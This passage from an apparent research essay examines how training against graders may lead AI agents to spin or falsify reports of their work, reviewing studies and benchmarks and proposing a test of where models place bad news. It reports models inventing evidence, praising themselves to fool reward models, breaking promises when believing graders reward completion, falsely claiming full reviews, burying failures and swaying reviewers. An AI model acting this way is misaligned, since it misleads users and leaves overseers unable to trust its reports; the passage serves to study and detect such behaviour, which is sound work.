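A more suspicious evaluator removes that incentive but can create another. In another example, successful installations produce no message by default, so an evaluator who distrusts silence teaches the agent to print long logs that nobody wants to read. Graders who distrust every short, cheerful report might similarly push models towards long, defensive ones.

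Lang and colleagues also tried building the evaluator's beliefs into the training procedure. In simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three of four tests, but in the fourth the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices could not show how much worse suppression was.

### Evaluators before and after training

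In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models harder for people to evaluate. They trained one small model to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more when they were right.

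For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they had too little human data to train a reward model. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on simple tests like these.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
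|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though it was hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, their accuracy fell below chance. The evaluators did not put in less effort when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

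To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Accuracy rose, while evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. The new reward removed much of the incentive to persuade, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted increased much less than under the original rewards. In the question task, however, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

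The model trained to answer questions invented evidence and selected quotations that supported its wrong answers. These quotations are the closest thing in the experiment to spin, since each one could be accurate. The model trained to program wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on simple tests, which its faulty programs tended to pass. The experiment shows that the models learned to persuade, but the researchers did not record whether strong points came earlier in the arguments after training.

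Both models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. The time limit also matters, because three minutes is too short to check an argument against a whole passage. A grader checking a short closing message against a long agent log has a similar problem.

### Models trained on their own verdicts

Automated graders can produce the same result without human feedback. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model answer grade-school maths questions, judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on those judgments. When the model accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, training made answers like the accepted one more likely. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

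In five runs with Google's Gemma 3 12B, the results on 256 new questions were:

| Run | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% |
| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% |
| 5 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% |

In runs 1, 2 and 4, the model got better at satisfying the judge but not at maths. The other two runs used the same procedure and showed no inflation. A developer who trained one model and found no increase in spin could therefore have been lucky.

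Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the models answer in a short format that suppressed their reasoning, so that there would be wrong answers for the judge to accept. With one of Alibaba's Qwen models in this format, the judge came to accept 94% of answers when only 20% were correct. When a Qwen model of the same size could reason at length and began at 84% accuracy, the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points. Spin should be limited in the same way, because it can raise a job's score only if the job has something to play down.

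As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correct answers prevented the problem. In this control, which used the same data and training method, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed.

Zhou also found a way to make the judge reliable without giving it the correct answers. When a Qwen judge was told to solve the problem itself before scoring, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could see the candidate's answer both times, and seeing it had apparently biased the judge towards it.

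In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched its own. Zhou used this version as the reward in three new Gemma runs. The judge's acceptance rate stayed almost equal to the true accuracy, and it accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers. But the method needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, writing a solution first made the smallest judge less reliable and the larger ones more reliable.

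A report on a web page can't be graded against a single correct answer. But a grader could check the log to see whether the page had reached its target loading time, and record the result before reading the agent's report. Zhou leaves such open-ended tasks to future work.

### Where learned praise appears

Models trained against automated graders have also learned to praise their own output, and in two cases researchers reported where in the output the praise appeared. In *SALMON*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built a reward model that scores answers according to written principles. In early experiments, the model trained against it often praised itself at the end of its answers.

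The researchers then tested this tactic by adding a few sentences that praised the response as "helpful, natural, accurate, and safe". The reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers fell from 72.1% to 17.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. After they gave the reward model a principle against answers that contain comments about themselves, accuracy rose to 89.8%. The same version scored only 69.8% on ordinary pairs, so the praise had probably become a clue to which answer was worse. A grader told to watch for spin could take a similar shortcut and mark down any cheerful opening.

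*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes a similar habit in a model that predicts what a terminal, website or other tool would display in response to an agent's command. A judge scored the predictions for qualities such as accuracy and realism. The model learned to insert assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions.

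The developers used three remedies. Programs checked some of the predictions and supplied a tenth of the reward. Where only one output could be right, the judge checked for an exact match, so praise could not raise the reward. The developers also hid the model's reasoning from the judge in case it contained praise. The assurances of success appeared in simulated tool output, but similar ones in an agent's report could sway a judge for the same reason.

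The closest example to front-loading comes from a system that improved prompts automatically. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that the system found a judge gave great weight to certain keywords, then changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of them. The result scored well although the preamble added no meaning.

This does show that optimising against a grader can put material that scores well at the front. But the system rewrote a prompt without changing the model's weights, and the preamble contained approved vocabulary rather than good news. The same keywords might have scored as well at the end. In *SALMON*, where training did change the model, the praise came last. Comments on an answer naturally follow it, so this placement does not show that endings affect the score more. None of these experiments tested whether training makes a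 model move a weakness further down a report.

### False claims about work the grader cannot see

OpenAI's o-series reasoning models sometimes claim to have done work they have not done. Halstead and Westover describe one case where a model falsely said it had done an exhaustive search. They suggest that such claims may result from how OpenAI trained these models to follow its written rules for behaviour. In that training, a reward model scored the final output without access to the reasoning behind it. The reward model could not distinguish a real search from a false claim of one, so the false claim might score just as well.

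This would be a practical case of the problem that Lang and colleagues analysed, but it is only a hypothesis. The wording of the question also mattered, since the model tended to answer more truthfully when Halstead and Westover removed a comment implying that a certain number was prime. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with a grader that sees the reasoning and one with a grader that doesn't, and compare how often each makes false claims.

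OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a way to reward a model for admitting failure. After its main answer, the model writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. A different reward model scores only the confession, on whether it covers every objective, judges compliance accurately and mentions uncertainties. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model doesn't lose reward by admitting a fault.

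OpenAI found that the confessions were usually accurate in tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* adds that confessions became more accurate during training even as the model learned to exploit the reward for its main answers. The reward for confessions was just as exploitable, but admitting the exploit reliably earned it. When confessions were wrong, it was usually because the model was confused, for example by ambiguous instructions, or had not noticed a mistake.

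With this separation, the model in the scoring example could still collect 8 points for a spun report and then earn a second reward for admitting the missed target. Someone who read only the main answer would be no better informed, because the weakness would be buried in a secondary document. The confession would be more useful to an evaluator, who could check whether each fault it listed also appeared in the main answer, and how prominently.

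### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

Training could strengthen spin as a habit without the model representing the grader. A model might instead form beliefs about what its grader rewards and write accordingly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model whose goal is a high score will behave identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intend.

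The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents stating the reverse. The documents had to mention both parties because a model might otherwise assume that its developers wanted whatever the grader rewarded.

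Both copies were then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The researchers ran this test on two snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken early and late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
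|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early snapshot's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late one's by 78. In one example from the paper, the late snapshot makes the promise, breaks it and does not tell the user. An evaluator would look for this kind of omission in a report, though Højmark and colleagues chose the example for illustration. Beliefs about the grader also affected the late snapshot more than the early one in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

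A similar trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader's supposed preference when it conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was among those three. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two.

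The method seems fairly reliable. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, it identified the right one in most tests, although the model trained to please users often appeared to favour the grader. They also applied it to a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one choice of coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

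None of these tests involved the order of facts in a report, and the o3 snapshots are not the version that OpenAI released. Still, the results suggest a second way for spin to arise. A reward-seeking model that believed graders skimmed could put the good news first even if it had never been rewarded for doing so. It could also write plain reports whenever it expected a careful reader, including in an evaluation for spin, which would make it harder to catch than a model with a fixed habit. Researchers could adapt the method by inventing documents about graders who read only openings and graders who penalise late disclosure, then comparing where each copy of the model puts the bad news.

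### Other explanations

A model that puts good news first may simply be imitating the spin in its training text. Misleading habits can exist before any feedback, as in Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which already invented evidence. Training on feedback then made the invented evidence more convincing and the arguments more consistent.

Imitation alone cannot explain why evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, because the same models were measured before and after. It also fits poorly with the self-praise in *SALMON*, since people rarely end an explanation by calling it helpful and safe. But imitation and reward can work together if the starting model writes a few spun reports and the grader's scores make them more common.

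Instructions may also cause spin. Developers and users often ask for short answers with the main point first, and models learn to write that way. But a model that followed such a request faithfully would open with a failure when the main result was a failure, as the plain web-page report does. The request would not explain why a model opened with a minor success instead. Such requests might still make spin more harmful, because people who expect the main point at the top may stop reading there.

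A model might also learn the wrong rule from accurate grading. Højmark and colleagues give two examples from earlier research in which the wrong rule had worked during training. One agent, rewarded for collecting a coin, learned to run to the right instead. A program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray.

The same could happen with reports. If most jobs in training succeeded, a good report would usually begin with a success. The model could then learn the rule "open with good news" instead of the intended rule, "open with the main result". The two rules lead to the same report until a job fails. The model could learn the wrong rule even if graders didn't favour spin, so the spin would be a failure of generalisation rather than reward hacking.

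The controls in Wen's and Zhou's experiments count against this explanation for the persuasive wrong answers, because changing the reward largely removed the effect. Nobody has run an equivalent control for the order of good and bad news, and the remedy depends on the cause. If the model had learned the wrong rule, training it on more failed jobs should correct this, provided that the grader marked down reports that hid the failure. If the grader scored spun reports higher, more failed jobs would only give the model more chances to learn spin. Højmark and colleagues warn that extra examples may not fix a reward-seeking model either. It could earn full marks on all of them by predicting what the grader rewards, leaving training nothing to correct.

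## Checking an agent's report against the record of its work

An evaluator can catch a misleading report without knowing what caused it. The most direct way is to compare the report with the log of the agent's work.

### How to audit a report

The steps below draw on the instructions for a judge model in Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares claims with records in much the same way.

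1. List the checkable claims in the report, such as "all tests pass" or "I read every file". Skip plans, questions and clearly labelled guesses.
2. For each claim, find the evidence that the agent had when it made the claim.
3. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. An unsupported claim may be true, but nothing in the record establishes it.
4. Go through the user's request and the record, list the tasks the agent skipped and the errors it met, and check whether the report mentions each one.

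Suppose the agent in the web-page example had added two claims to its report:

| Claim | What the log contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Memory use fell by 18% | Measurements before and after that show this drop | Supported |
| The page works in all major browsers | A test in one browser | Unsupported |
| All tests pass | A final test run with two failures | Contradicted |

The log might also show that the agent switched off the page's search box to save memory. If the report never mentioned the search box, only the fourth step would reveal the change.

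The evidence for a claim has to be about the same thing as the claim. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version and the new version had not started. Another agent filtered a code checker's output down to one line, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then told the user that everything was clean, although the line shows only that the check ran.

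Auditors also disagree about how much evidence a claim needs. Transluce counts it as overselling if an agent reports that something works without having tested or observed it, whereas Yang and colleagues do not fault a claim merely because a test is missing. Two teams could therefore find different rates of overselling in the same reports.

### Reviews that skipped files

OverclaimBench, the set of five file-review tasks that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026, audits only one kind of claim. Agents had to review between 100 and 519 files, and the researchers checked whether the agents had opened every file. The tasks were a security audit, a cloud infrastructure check, a software release decision, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a plan based on a software team's backlog.

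The prompts did not pressure the agents to cheat, and they asked each agent to explain the scope of its review. For the eight commercial models, all the files in a task fitted into the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. A program counted a file as read once a single line unique to that file appeared in the agent's context. When an agent had missed a file, a judge model read the agent's report and decided how the agent had described the gap.

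Each of twelve models did every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each task so they could see what the reviews missed.

| Run | Number of runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, agent claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
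| Incomplete, agent did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, agent admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Agent opened every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. An auditor who checked only whether the claims were true would miss this.

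Agents missed defects because they skipped files, and false claims then hid the misses. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete let users know this, but they missed even more defects, partly because many of their runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to find.

The share of incomplete runs that misled the user, either by a false claim or by silence, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, and was 93.6% for the three GPT-5.6 models together. Before those three models came out, OpenAI had tried to reduce false claims in its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

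An evaluator should look for omissions as well as false claims. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, so a test that counted only false claims would have ranked it as the most honest. But in another 65.9% of those runs, it did not disclose that the review was incomplete.

A second experiment shows the same shift from false claims to silence. Six models did the tasks again, 600 times with instructions to delegate part of the reading to subagents (agents working under the main one) and 600 times without subagents.

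| | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Agent claimed a full review | 207 | 98 |
| Agent did not disclose the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Agent admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegating to subagents made the reviews more thorough and halved the number of false claims. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent misled the user 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.7% without subagents. The main agent may not have known what its subagents had skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote a document in which Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

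These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. The researchers chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. However, their generous rule for crediting files missed some false claims. For example, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen only 57% of their lines, and the run counted as complete because it had opened every file.

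The judge model was fairly consistent. It labeled each incomplete run eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or merely kept quiet, so they did not affect the overall share of misleading reports.

### Reports from real programming sessions

Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They randomly sampled sessions, selected one report from each, and checked 435 reports against the session records. In 162 of them (37.24%), they found at least one unfaithful claim, one that the record contradicted or that went beyond what it established. A hundred of those reports contained two or more. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could not settle some claims from the surviving records.

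Transluce used a judge model to look for overselling in the same collection and found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions. In 3,627 sessions from its own staff's work, the figure was 0.1%. Most of the difference between 1.8% and 37.24% probably comes from the threshold, since a case counted as severe only if it involved serious consequences, such as untested code going live, or flagrant conduct. In one severe case, an agent's tool for putting questions to the user returned 16 empty answers, and the agent invented a decision for each and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. In a milder case, not counted in the 1.8%, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page, which was behind a login.

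To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Some claims fell into more than one category:

- 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.
- 13.3% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check.
- 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation.
- 8.3% credited real work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version.

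Agents that overstated their results had typically done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done" while the user's request was still open. Another tested a plugin with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung as soon as the user tried it.

Some of these errors are honest mistakes rather than spin. One agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10, which did not make the project look better. The 37.24% figure includes such mistakes and leaves out reports that mislead through true statements. The 69.3% figure may also be unrepresentative, because users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong explanation of why something works.

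The 339 claims came from a larger study of 20,574 sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026). According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the problems the study identified. Yang and colleagues add that this share had grown over time. The figure is a share of problems, not of sessions or reports. It leaves out false claims that nobody noticed, because Tang's team identified reporting faults through developers' objections.

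Correcting a false report takes time. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, users typically sent three more messages after the report before the problem was settled, and the agent spent a median of 5.6 minutes on it. A few much longer cases raised the average to 12.7 minutes.

### Automating the audit

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which prompts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report, compare each one with the log, and check for the four kinds of error listed above. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and logs with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

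They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' published rates.

| | FaithDetector | One-line request |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |
| Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

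The one-line request missed two-fifths of the unfaithful claims. For example, one agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but users had to press a "Load more" button. FaithDetector caught this error, but it was sometimes too strict. Another claim was that installing some software had created a certain file. The installation normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

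The experiment doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's instructions caused the difference. People also checked the reports used for scoring, but Yang and colleagues warn that the labels may share some of the detector's errors.

Such a detector examines the claims in a report, so an agent can satisfy it by claiming less. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour leaving things out. They suggest testing a grader on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one with too many caveats. The grader should give all three the same mark for the work and different marks for the reporting. They also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

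Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research often used one AI agent to review another's work and found that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Reviewers did better on straightforward work when they were told not to trust existing descriptions. When a working agent launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a more lenient review. An evaluator should therefore choose the reviewer, write its instructions and have it start from the log. In OverclaimBench, a program determined which files the agent had opened, so the agent's report could not influence that part of the audit.

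### Claims of success on unfinished work

In April 2026, Greenblatt named the broader pattern "apparent-success-seeking", a tendency to make work look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. For example, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed.

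When Greenblatt asked the agent directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. In Greenblatt's experience, at least the Claude models typically leave the gap out of the report but admit it as soon as someone asks. Adding a direct question to an audit takes little effort, but it can't replace the audit, because the user has to suspect a problem before asking.

Greenblatt gives no systematic counts, but Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) provide some in *AgentSWE*. They asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared each coding agent's final report with its logs, its files and the feedback it had received.

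| | Building a new agent | Improving an existing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Reports that the record contradicted | 6 | 3 |

The record contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Qwen3.6 reported that its research agent was complete and that all its citations worked. One round earlier, a judge had given the agent 5 out of 100 on both test cases and found no matching citations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out of its report four tasks on which its changes had made performance worse, although it had noted them in its own log.

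In a third group of tasks, coding agents added features to existing agents. Of the 33 agents they delivered, 13 also reported outcomes that their own logs or files contradicted.

Wang and colleagues counted a report as false only if it contradicted the record, not if the product later failed on new test cases. The rate of false reports is very different from the rate of later failure, because the newly built agents averaged only 11.2 out of 100 on the new cases. Eleven of them had scored at least 90 on the two cases their builders could see, then averaged 9.9 on the rest. A builder could truthfully report the high score and still leave its user with a poor product. The log would not contain the later failure, but an auditor could notice how few cases the builder had tested.

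### Research agents that reported negative results

Agents do not always favour the more flattering account. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's two papers and rejected both.

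The researchers read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results when the experiments failed. Seven of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to select favourable results or analyses. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agents, which were instructed to check their subagents' work, caught all five cases.

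Agents can also overclaim negative results. In one paper, the agent tried a few possible signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Some of the researchers' collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. The agents were also somewhat selective in what they emphasized. One of the automated reviewers they consulted was much more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its verdict as important context in their final reports.

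The repeated reviews may explain why these agents were more candid than those in OverclaimBench. Reviewers kept objecting to weak evidence, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In a third run, GPT-5.6 Sol also received reviews of its drafts and reported a negative finding. This would fit the idea that models adapt their reports to their graders, but the study had no comparison group without reviews, and three runs are too few to settle it.

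### Buried admissions pass the audit

None of these audits scores how prominently an agent discloses a weakness. OverclaimBench can count an admission on the last page of a saved file as honest, although a user who read only the agent's reply would miss it.

Transluce's rules are a little stricter. The agent must disclose the specific gap in the same message as the claim, though a brief mention anywhere in that message is enough. A general invitation to report any problems does not count. Neither does a correction in a later message, because the judge assesses each claim at the point when the agent makes it.

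FaithDetector gives a verdict on each claim separately, so moving a true sentence from the top of a report to the bottom should not change the result. The AgentSWE researchers counted how many reports admitted partial completion or failure, but did not measure how far down the admission came.

Greenblatt describes a case in which several agents had worked on the same problem and one had cheated to get a better score. Another agent, asked to combine their approaches, described them in enough detail for a careful reader to spot the cheating but did not point it out. Greenblatt missed the cheating because these details were not prominent, and wasted time on the combined version.

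The spun web-page report would pass every step of the audit, because the log would support its claims and it mentions the missed target in its closing note.

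## Testing where a model puts good and bad news

To catch a buried admission, an evaluator has to measure where it appears in the report. No published study seems to have done this with the same model before and after training, so there is no direct evidence on whether models learn to front-load good news.

### The nearest existing tests

The closest test is in the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took logs of coding work with clear failures, such as failing tests or missing features, and put them in a model's context as if the model had done the work. The researchers then asked for a summary, either neutrally or with praise ("Looks like you did a great job!"), and counted how often the model left out the failures. Most older Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better, though slightly worse than Opus 4.8. The test scores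 a summary the same whether it admits the failure in the first line or the last.

Other studies are closely related, but none measures where training leads a model to put bad news. *Machine Bullshit* estimated that the harm of paltering to users rose from 0.49 to 0.89 after training on human feedback, but paltering concerns which truths a model tells, not their order. Wen and colleagues did not record the order of points, and *JANUS* measured how models ordered them only when responding to an instruction. The primacy score of Alessa and colleagues concerns the order of the source, not of the summary.

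The Mythos 5 system card also gives evidence that training can shape how a model presents its work. On coding tasks from its training, the model often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct and declared that it had followed instructions. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with being graded, all three habits became rarer and the model earned less reward. Graders had apparently been rewarding this style of presentation, though the researchers did not test the order of good and bad news.

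### A proposed test

The test proposed here combines published methods that nobody has run together. The positions and scores in the examples are hypothetical.

1. Choose tasks with one primary outcome each, and write down that outcome before any model reports on it.
2. Make two records of the same work that differ only in whether the primary outcome succeeded.
3. Give the model one record at a time and ask for a report in neutral words.
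4. Label each sentence of the report as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, and as important or minor.
5. Find the first sentence that reveals whether the primary outcome succeeded. Record its position, or record that there is no such sentence.
6. Do this with versions of the model from before and after training, and compare the results.

In the web-page example, one record would end with a loading time of 3.8 seconds and the other with 1.9. Both would contain the same 18% drop in memory use and fall in errors. A model that opens with the main result would start both reports with the loading time, while one that opens with good news would have a reason to start with memory use or errors instead only when the page took 3.8 seconds.

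A third record, in which the agent missed all three targets, would be a useful check. Failures may come late because the writer first explains what went wrong. That explanation would be more likely if the loading time still came late when there was no good news to put ahead of it.

The evaluator also needs to know that the model could have noticed the failure. For OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues listed every planted defect, and the lines needed to identify it, before running any agents. They then checked that a model reading only the relevant files reported the defect, and that it stopped reporting it once they removed it. The same checks would work for a missed target.

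Ready-made records ensure that both versions of the model describe the same work. If each version did the task itself, the trained one might succeed more often and have less bad news to report. However, the model then has to report on work it did not do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 warns that one model's logs are unlike those a newer model would produce. Some records should also be long. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research finds that overselling is worst on large, hard-to-check tasks, so short records might not produce it.

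The evaluator should not choose records because the trained model has already misled someone about them. For the Mythos 5 test, Anthropic deliberately chose logs in which the model then in training had written a misleading summary. This is a good way to find cases where a model is likely to mislead, but it would bias a comparison between that model and an earlier version, because the logs would be selected for the trained model's mistakes and not the earlier version's.

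The request could simply be "Summarise the work and its results." A direct question about the target would draw out the admission, and a warning could also change what the model discloses. In another of the Mythos 5 tests, models could see leaked information while solving problems. When the instructions called using this information "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention in its final explanation that it had used it. An evaluator could add a version of the request that praises the work, as Anthropic did, but should analyse the responses to it separately.

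### Measuring position

A judge model can find the relevant sentence without having to estimate its position. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of what service agents disclose to users, requires its judge to copy the exact words of a disclosure before labelling it "present". If the judge cannot find such words, the label is "absent". A program can then locate the quotation in the report and calculate:

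position = words before the sentence containing the quotation / total words in the report

A position of 0 means the report opens with the outcome, and a position near 1 means the outcome comes at the end. If a report uses another name for the outcome, such as "page speed", the judge can match the two names using the method that *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* tested.

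The rule has to define precisely what counts as revealing the outcome. The spun web-page report first mentions loading time after 18 of its 38 words, in "It also loads faster", a position of 0.47. But that sentence does not reveal that the page missed its target. The closing note does, at a position of 0.74, though only in figures. An evaluator could therefore record two positions, one for the figures and one for a plain statement of success or failure. For the spun report, the first would be 0.74 and the second would be recorded as missing, because the report never states the failure plainly. For the plain report, both would be 0.

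The importance labels on the other sentences help the evaluator catch false candour. A model could open its report with a trivial fault, such as a badly named file, and leave the missed target until the end. An evaluator who counted any unfavourable sentence as bad news would wrongly conclude that this report put bad news first. The evaluator can also pair each favourable sentence with each unfavourable one and calculate the percentage of pairs in which the favourable sentence comes first. A report with no tendency either way would score about 50%.

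### The placement gap

The key measure is the difference between the positions of bad and good news:

placement gap = average position when the outcome failed − average position when it succeeded

The gap will be small for a model that always summarises first, because it states the outcome early in both kinds of report, and for a model that always explains its method first, because it states the outcome late in both. The gap grows only if the model reports failures in a different place from successes.

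| | Position when the outcome succeeded | Position when it failed | Placement gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After training | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

In this example the model had a gap of 0.10 before training, perhaps from imitating human writers. That leaves 0.36 − 0.10 = 0.26 associated with training.

The same change in the gap could have different causes. Here, 0.18 of the 0.26 comes from successes moving earlier and only 0.08 from failures moving later. In a 200-word report, a success would appear 36 words sooner than before and a failure 16 words later. A reader looking for a failure would be only slightly worse off. An evaluator should therefore publish all four averages as well as the gap.

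The number of records needed depends on how much the gap varies from pair to pair. If the standard deviation is 0.4 both before and after training, an estimate of 0.26 from 100 pairs would have a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.37. Many reports on the same few records would not be a good substitute, because the result might depend on quirks of those tasks.

A sensible "before" version is one that can follow instructions but has not yet trained against graders, since a model that has only learned to continue text may not write usable reports. Outsiders will usually have to compare released models instead, and these differ in more than the amount of training. Anthropic found that final reports contradicted the work in 0.59% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, on tasks that both models had trained on. Rates across each model's full training are harder to compare,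 because each model trained on a different mix of tasks.

Even a clear rise in the gap would not prove that graders' preferences caused it. A stronger test would train two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with an ordinary grader and one with a grader that checks the log before reading the report. If only the copy with the ordinary grader developed a larger gap, the grading would be the likely cause. Each kind of training needs several runs, because the same procedure can give different results, as it did for Zhou.

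### Giving graders the same sentences in two orders

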